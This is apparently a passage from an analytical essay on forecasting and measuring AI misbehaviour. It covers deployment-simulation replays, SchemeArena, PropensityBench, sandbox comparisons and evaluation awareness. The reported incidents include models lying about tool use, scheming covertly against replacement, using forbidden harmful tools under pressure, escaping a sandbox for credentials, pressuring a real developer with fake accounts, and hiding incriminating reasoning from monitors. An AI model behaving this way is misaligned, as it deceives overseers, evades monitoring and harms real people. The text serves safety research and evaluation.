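Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could draw their prompts in proportion to real use, which would make the overall failure rate easier to interpret. But a benchmark of 10,000 prompts with WildChat's proportions would contain only about five on self-harm, far too few to measure how often a model fails on them. Testing each category thoroughly and then weighting the results by real use avoids this problem and lets readers who disagree with the weights substitute their own.

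## Can the same conversations be replayed through different models?

A developer that stores its users' conversations can standardise without sorting requests into categories, by giving two models the same conversations and counting how often each one misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method *deployment simulation*. They describe how OpenAI uses it and how well the results forecast a model's behaviour after release.

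### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose ChatGPT runs on model Y, and OpenAI wants to know how model X would behave in its place. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
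3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader model labels each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases X, the same grader labels a sample of X's real replies, and the researchers compare the forecast with the actual rate.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour when X answers openings from Y's traffic, and r(X) for X's rate in its own deployment. In this notation, the model before the arrow writes the reply and the one after it supplied the conversations. If h is an opening and p_Y(h) is its share of Y's traffic, then

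r(X → Y) = Σₕ p_Y(h) × π_X(misbehaviour | h)

Replaying Y's openings through Y itself gives r(Y → Y), which has the same weights p_Y(h), so any difference between the two rates, apart from chance, must come from the replies. This is direct standardisation with Y's traffic as the reference mix. It leaves no gaps in the data and avoids the problem of broad categories, because both models answer exactly the same requests.

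The developer still has to choose which configuration to replay the conversations through. The replay in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) leaves out the safeguards around the model. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break the harassment policy, and expects the rate in the real product to be lower.

### How good were the forecasts?

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, taken from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about tools. They revised these forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

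Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have a correlation of about 0.87.

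Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

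The gap between replay and Challenging Prompts is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. In the ten cases where the prompts predicted a direction, they were right seven times and replay nine times. The 1.5-fold cut-off also can't be applied before release, because it depends on the outcome. Across all 27 changes, large and small, replay was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

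The other method simply assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. To compare the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used a standard measure of how surprising the outcome was:

loss = −[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)] / N

Here f is the forecast, N is the number of replies sampled and K is the number that show the misbehaviour. A lower loss means a better forecast. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the study gives no evidence that replay forecasts better than the old rates (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release and the revised ones showed no significant advantage either (p = 0.64 and 0.20).

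A few behaviours largely determine this result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that the old rate couldn't predict. Its forecast for fabricated facts was poor, and these two results almost cancel in the total loss. Most of the remaining deficit comes from *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

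When successive models behave alike, the old model's rates often predict the new model's better than replay does. Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, old rates can't help developers choose between two unreleased models or reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many others an audit would miss.

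### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error, expressed as the ratio of the forecast rate to the actual rate. Only the openings differ within the first bracket, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second bracket keeps the model and the source of the openings the same, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

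Differences between the replay environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so an imperfect copy could suppress it.

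A faulty environment distorts a comparison between two models less than it distorts a forecast of how often each will misbehave. If it halves the rate of a misbehaviour in both models, the ratio between the rates stays the same. But if only one model has learned to misuse the browser, an environment that hides the misuse makes the comparison too favourable to that model.

The factor of 2.5 comes from two similar models that served the same product a few months apart. The mix of conversations could matter far more when comparing a consumer chatbot with a specialist tool.

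Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than between adjacent ones, but for the most variable behaviours, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so changes in what users asked for may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

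### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. A coding agent also needs files to edit and services to query, and these may have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the replay is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model had to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access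 to network services.

These extra resources help less when the new model does something different, because the original conversation only shows how the tools responded to the old model. The simulation may therefore be least realistic where the two models differ most.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. (The earlier GPT-5.5 card used this level without defining it, as thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5*.) Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. Neither model received any at level 4.

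This comes much closer to comparing dispositions than two crude rates would, because both models faced the same tasks. But the counts are small. If we treat them as independent, they are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Each model also ran with its own system prompt, so this compares configurations rather than weights alone. Astra didn't do better on everything, since the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

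More seriously, the monitor relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so Astra may have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. The size of this effect is unknown. Astra also did better on the card's other tests, some of which assess actions.

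### Can a model tell that it is in a replay?

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, its measured π won't match its π in real use. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that they are part of a test than invented ones. To check, Williams and colleagues had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests. Exam-style questions and other obvious features of the format seemed to make the traditional tests recognisable.

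They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for two signs of evaluation awareness:

| Sign in the model's reasoning | Real use | Replay | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| It considers how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

Both signs were rarer in replay than in real use. A reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that replays without simulated tools contain fewer such surprises.

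GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations here, which is probably the easiest case. In the later Codex comparison, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replays and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Astra clearly showed more of these signs than Sol on identical tasks. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed them, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, which suggests that stated suspicion doesn't explain the difference. This check can't rule out suspicion that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning.

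### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting behaviour rates with the models' actual rates. The average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

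Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots differently. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the conversations sampled had at most two user messages. Its forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, with raw errors about 37 times as large as for the other two. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6-fold across all eight behaviours, though a few extreme errors may explain the discrepancy.

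Researchers can use a public collection of conversations to compare models from different companies on the same mix. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios that target serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect a general difference in quality between models. If so, we can learn little about rare, serious harms from the agreement.

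The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. No one seems to have independently replicated deployment simulation so far. Outsiders can run the WildChat part, but they need a developer's private data to check whether the forecasts come true.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. Someone might push harder after a refusal, or come to rely on a model that flatters them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

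Most longer openings also include replies written by the old model, which can hide a real difference between the models. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and then asks for more, whatever the answer. The old model, Y, agrees to the first request half the time, and model X agrees a tenth of the time. Both models agree to the second request 40% of the time if the first reply was an agreement, and never otherwise. In its own deployment, X would agree to the second request in 4% of conversations (0.1 × 0.4). In a replay of Y's conversations, half the openings already contain Y's agreement, so X agrees to the second request in 20% of them, as often as Y does. Replaying only the first request would avoid this problem but miss misbehaviour that emerges later in a conversation.

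Old conversations also can't show what people will do with permissions that the old model didn't have. If Y couldn't make payments, its traffic contains no payments on which to test X. The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from developers who build ChatGPT's models into their own software, so the forecasts may not hold for these uses.

Measuring rare harms takes far more conversations than a replay normally includes. OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. As a next step, Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the openings that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for their overrepresentation. That still wouldn't reveal a harm that arises only in situations missing from the old traffic.

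Finally, like Yu and colleagues' calibrated frequencies, these rates don't measure how much harm the behaviour would cause. The ChatGPT study counts every instance of a behaviour equally, and the Codex comparison only ranks actions by severity level.

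## Can controlled tests measure disposition apart from the setting?

In a controlled test, researchers build the situation themselves instead of taking it from old conversations, so they can hold parts of the setting fixed or change them on purpose. They use four main designs, often in combination:

| Design | What researchers change | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | They remove classifiers and other outside filters | The weights |
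| One environment | They swap one model for another | Tasks, tools and permissions |
| Varied features | They switch one feature of the environment on or off | The model and the other features |
| Rising pressure | They push harder until the model misbehaves or the test ends | The model, the task and the tools |

### Turning the safeguards off

A classifier can mask a model's disposition, so testers switch the classifier off to see how often the weights produce a harmful action. This doesn't remove the rest of the setting, because the testers still choose the model's instructions, its tools and what it can access.

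Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which that choice mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

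Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The rate is also specific to these weights and this environment. Without the internet connection, Mythos 5 might have tried the same things but couldn't have reached anyone outside the simulation. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

### Putting different models in one environment

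In November 2026 Anthropic compared three of its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

This comparison is direct standardisation with a very narrow reference mix. All three models faced the same opportunities, so differences in users or permissions can't explain why Mythos 5 did this about twelve times as often as the other two. The sandbox had to be weakened because a secure one would have stopped every attempt, and all three models would have had zero successes. Mythos 5.2's low rate is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill, because it is newer and more capable than Mythos 5.

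It is unclear whether the newer models did better because improved training taught them to respect limits or because they noticed they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about the same question in connection with the July incident, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied features of the environment to find out what leads models to *scheme*, meaning to pursue a misaligned goal in secret. They built 400 scenarios in which a model has a harmless task, such as a security audit at a bank, that it can complete without scheming. They could then add a long-term goal to the instructions, such as ensuring that the organisation keeps using the model. They could also add pressure, such as a warning that the model will be replaced if it fails.

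With neither pressure nor a long-term goal, models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure alone raised this rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised it to 74% for OpenAI's o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. Adding pressure as well made little difference.

Each model faced the same scenarios with and without the goal, so the goal caused the jump of roughly 50 points. But the goal came from the instructions, so a model that pursues it is partly doing what it was told. The jump therefore shows how readily these models use covert means to pursue a goal they are given, not that they have such goals of their own. The rate with both features off is better evidence of their own inclinations, but there are two reasons to distrust its size.

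Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a light hint. This is sensible for a stress test, but it makes all the rates higher than they would be in an unselected set of tasks. It probably also exaggerates the effect of the goal, since they selected scenarios using runs that included the goal.

The other reason is the judge, a language model (Qwen3-32B) that decided which runs counted as scheming. Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on a sample of runs. It flagged every run that people considered scheming. People agreed with 83.03% of its scheming verdicts and with 83.03% of its verdicts overall. These three figures are consistent only if the judge flagged *every* run in the sample, including the 17% that people considered innocent. It can't have done that in the main experiment, or all the rates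 would have been 100%, but the check provides no evidence that it can recognise an innocent run. False alarms distort the results most where real scheming is rare, so the figure of 22% to 32% is the least certain.

### Raising the pressure

Researchers who expect misbehaviour to be rare can increase the pressure on a model until it misbehaves. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *self-proliferation* (a model copying itself or gathering resources).

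In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools for completing it, a safe one and a harmful one. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with a notice that the system behind it is at fault, so the model has to keep failing, give up or break the rule. After a first round without pressure, the model receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 turns to respond to each. The messages apply one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the model. The harmful tool is simulated and needs no input, so even a model with no knowledge of chemistry can choose it. The test therefore measures P(tries) from the earlier product, but not P(succeeds).

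A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it *ever* uses the harmful tool, averaged over the four domains. The table gives the scores (in percent) for six of the 12 models:

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Same, but the harmful tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
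| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look the same without pressure but very different under it, so a test without pressure would have missed the difference. The names of the tools also matter. Under pressure, o4-mini does better than o3-mini when the harmful tool has an alarming name but worse when it has a harmless one, even though the tool's function and the warnings are the same. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, over 99% of the answers were "no", so asking a model about the rules is evidently a poor substitute for observing what it does.

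Pressure may not explain the entire rise from 18.6% to 46.9%. The lower figure covers one round and the higher one up to 13, so models had many more chances to use the harmful tool. If Claude Sonnet 4 had the same 3.6% chance of using it in every round, it would have used it in as many as 1 − (1 − 0.036)¹³ = 38% of scenarios after 13 rounds, far more than the actual 12.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the 12 models whose score exceeds the ceiling calculated this way (77.8% against 39%). Its chance of using the harmful tool must have risen as the rounds went on, either because of the messages or because the safe tool kept failing. A comparison group that received the same number of neutral reminders would help separate these explanations.

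The differences in rounds and tools may also explain why pressure seems to matter so much more here than in SchemeArena. Ruan and colleagues add pressure once, to a task that the model is supposed to be able to finish honestly, whereas Sehwag and colleagues repeat and intensify it while the model still has no honest way to finish the task.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They found a correlation of only about 0.10 and concluded that capability and propensity are largely separate. A figure caption links higher ratings to more misbehaviour, while the main text links them to more safety. This inconsistency hardly matters, because with 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result gives no reason to expect capable models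 to be safer, but it doesn't rule out a substantial relationship in either direction.

### Placing a model on a scale

These scores are averages over the scenarios the researchers chose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to describe the model and the task separately. It adapts *item response theory*, which psychologists use to score exams. In the standard version, the chance of a correct answer keeps rising with the test-taker's ability. Many propensities don't work like that, because a model can have too much or too little of them, just as an adviser can be too cautious or too reckless.

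In their model, an AI system has a position θ on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to +3, and each task has an interval of suitable positions, from b_l to b_u. The chance of success is high inside the interval and falls away on both sides:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, r is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 sets how steeply the chance drops at the edges. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the interval. At the edges, the chance is close to one half. The model is called *bilogistic* because it multiplies two S-curves. If too much of a trait never does harm, b_u goes to infinity and the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

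One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the right answer. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a very reckless one would try for the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the interval runs from −3 to 1. Half its width is r = 2, which with a = 1 gives a′ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

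DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, one of the more cautious models tested, has θ = 1.10. The first factor is σ(1.65 × 4.10) ≈ 0.999, the second is σ(1.65 × −0.10) ≈ 0.459, and the divisor is σ(3.30)² ≈ 0.930. The model's chance of picking the $30 gamble is 0.999 × 0.459 / 0.930 ≈ 49%. The same calculation gives 99% for GPT-4o (θ = −1.34), which is near the middle of the interval, and 63% for Llama 3.2 (θ = −2.79), which is close to the reckless end.

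In practice, researchers estimate θ by giving a model about 250 such questions with known intervals and finding the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. GPT-4.1 assigns the intervals using a written guide.

If this worked for harmful behaviour, we could predict a model's behaviour in many situations from one number, much as we can predict an electron's from its charge. The evidence so far is modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of how much each question demands of 18 abilities. They then added ratings of the propensities that each question calls for. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. On benchmarks that the program hadn't seen in training, the extra ratings raised accuracy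 by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from chance.

A gain of 0.019 is small, and it isn't really a test of θ, because the added ratings describe the questions and the model's own position on the scale was not an input. The result suggests that propensities affect success on ordinary exam questions, but a direct test would use a model's θ to predict its answers on new tasks. The experiments measured risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, and none of them involved harm.

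Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method in October to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism, with 8,376 questions. They have not yet used it to measure any AI system. They checked only whether a second language model would assign each finished question the interval it was written to have. The second model gave exactly the same interval for 30.5% of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. On a seven-level scale, a one-level error at either end could noticeably shift the estimate of θ.

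Romero and colleagues suggest placing a system on these scales by shifting it with system prompts and estimating θ from its answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had already done this with seven prompts, ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. For most models and traits, the position the prompt called for and the measured position had a correlation of at least 0.9.

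Even if a few sentences of instructions can move a model from reckless to cautious, θ describes the model and the prompt together, not the prompt alone. A situation x includes the system prompt, so the same weights have a different θ under each prompt. The θ measured without a prompt is one of these values, and there is no special reason to treat it as the model's true character, especially since deployers usually add instructions.

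The whole pattern of responses to the prompts is a property of the weights, and it differs between models. When prompts asked for more introversion or extraversion, Llama 3.3 followed them almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), while one of Nvidia's Nemotron models barely followed them (0.12). Llama 3.2 stayed cautious about answering beyond its knowledge even when the prompt pushed it the other way. A deployer would want to know both where a model starts and how far instructions can move it. The correlation doesn't measure how far a model moves, because even slight shifts can produce a high correlation if they follow the order of the instructions.

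### What if the model recognises the test?

Evaluation awareness is a more serious objection to these designs than to replays, because models recognise invented scenarios as tests far more often than they do real conversations.

Recent models consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented results from tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

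A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If c is the share of runs in which the model considers that it may be in a test, then

measured rate = c × (rate when it does) + (1 − c) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose c was also 96% in Anthropic's sandbox comparison, where Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios. If suspecting a test makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% whether or not the model suspects one. If the model never does this when it suspects a test, all the cases come from the other 4% of runs, and its rate in those runs is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. We can't tell from the measured figure alone which of these is nearer the truth.

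One reply is that a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that used models' internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test was linked to an actual choice. The audit found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. So awareness influences behaviour less often than the 96% figure might suggest, but far too often to ignore. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

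A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems. The people in the original incident were real, so a model that believes it is only being tested can still cause harm.

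Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. This seems right, because a model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it will do so in at least one situation, and it may mistake a real situation for a test. The objection mainly weakens the evidence from good behaviour, since a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be why it behaved well. The 39% for Mythos 5 is thus more informative than the 3.1% for its successor.

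Researchers can also try to keep the model from suspecting a test. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployments to do this. Another approach is to suppress the model's internal signal of test awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour got somewhat worse, which suggests that awareness had been improving the results. But the suppression may miss some of the awareness or disturb something else in the model.

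Researchers can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. Ruan and colleagues saw no sign of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of the models they tested, but acknowledge that some reasoning may stay hidden. (PropensityBench has a kind of pressure called "evaluation awareness", but this means telling the model that fewer people are checking its work. It doesn't measure whether the model has spotted the test.)

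### From the test to other settings

Results from tests without safeguards apply most directly to deployments without safeguards, such as when someone downloads open weights and runs them without filters. For a product with classifiers, the results show how many harmful actions the classifiers will need to catch in similar situations, but not how many they will miss.

A comparison in one environment supports a ranking in similar environments. Mythos 5 would probably also overstep more often than Opus 5.5 on a company's badly secured server, because a twelvefold gap can persist even when the settings differ considerably. The much smaller gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily reverse. Neither result is much evidence of how the models would advise someone with an eating disorder.

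When researchers vary one feature, the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to other settings than the size. A long-term goal increased scheming in every model for which Ruan and colleagues give a figure, so a company that writes such goals into an agent's instructions has reason to watch that agent more closely. The company shouldn't expect scheming in three-quarters of tasks, since its tasks haven't been selected for making models scheme.

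A pressure test shows that a failure is possible and roughly what causes it, but not how often it will happen in use. In PropensityBench, when the safe tool was broken and pressure mounted, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool 79.0% of the time and o3 10.5%. Suppose a company's agents behave the same way and meet this situation in one task out of 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then use the harmful tool about 7.9 times per 100,000 tasks and o3 about once. If the situation arose in one task out of 100, the figures would be 790 and 105. The company has to find out from its own records how often this situation arises.

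## What if the model's disposition changes its exposure?

Standardised scores, replays and controlled tests all assume that a model's disposition doesn't affect its exposure. But how people use a model depends partly on what it is like. A company may give an agent access to its servers because the agent did well on smaller jobs, and someone who wants help with a crime will look for a model that doesn't refuse. A model with a better disposition can therefore cause more harm if people respond by using it in riskier ways.

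### The total effect and the direct effect

Suppose a successor to model B halves both of its conditional harm rates, to 1.5 harms per 100,000 ordinary interactions and 50 per 100,000 risky ones. Only 1% of model B's interactions were risky. Customers trust the successor more and give it more delicate work, so 10% of its interactions are risky. The table gives harms per 100,000 interactions:

| Share of risky interactions | Model B | Successor |
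|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.97 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 12.70 | 6.35 |

The successor does half as much harm as model B on either mix. But when it replaces model B, usage also shifts from the 1% mix to the 10% mix, so harm per 100,000 interactions rises from 3.97 to 6.35.

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, distinguishes two effects here. The model's disposition and ability affect how much people trust it, their trust affects the tasks and permissions they give it, and these affect the harm. The disposition also affects harm directly, through what the model does in each situation. The *total effect* of replacing model B includes both routes. The *controlled direct effect* includes only the direct one, because it holds the mix at the same value m for both models. If R is the number of harms per 100,000 interactions, then

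total effect = R(successor, successor's mix) − R(B, B's mix) = 6.35 − 3.97 = +2.38

controlled direct effect = R(successor, m) − R(B, m)

The controlled direct effect is −1.99 if m is 1% risky and −6.35 if it is 10% risky. The effect varies with m for the same reason that Kitagawa's method produced an interaction term.

The difference between two standardised scores estimates the controlled direct effect, with m set to the reference mix. It therefore omits any harm a model causes by changing its own exposure. On a reference mix with 1% risky requests, the successor appears to prevent two harms per 100,000 interactions, although the people affected by it suffer 2.4 more harms.

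The successor does more harm per interaction than model B did only if its risky share exceeds about 5.1%. If that share were 4%, the riskier use would cancel about three-quarters of the improvement.

A comparison before and after the release measures the total effect only if model B's mix would have stayed the same without the successor. Customers might have been moving riskier work to AI anyway. If model B's risky share would have risen above about 3.5% without the successor, releasing the successor reduced harm per interaction, even though the rate rose after the release. So evidence that people are using newer models for riskier work isn't enough to show that better models caused the change.

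### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, on essentially every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. It compared the model to a careful, experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places.

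Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability increases the risk:

1. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly.
2. It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less.
3. People can productively give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, which tempts them to watch it less closely.

Only the third reason involves a change in exposure. The first two would apply even if the new model had the same tasks, tools and supervisors as the old one, so a good standardised comparison could detect them but would miss the third. Anthropic reported that its staff had come to use the model broadly, often with more powerful tools and less human interaction than earlier models had.

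Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". One protection it listed depends on the model being unreliable. Anthropic doesn't trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review, and the checks that catch mistakes would also limit the damage from sabotage. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

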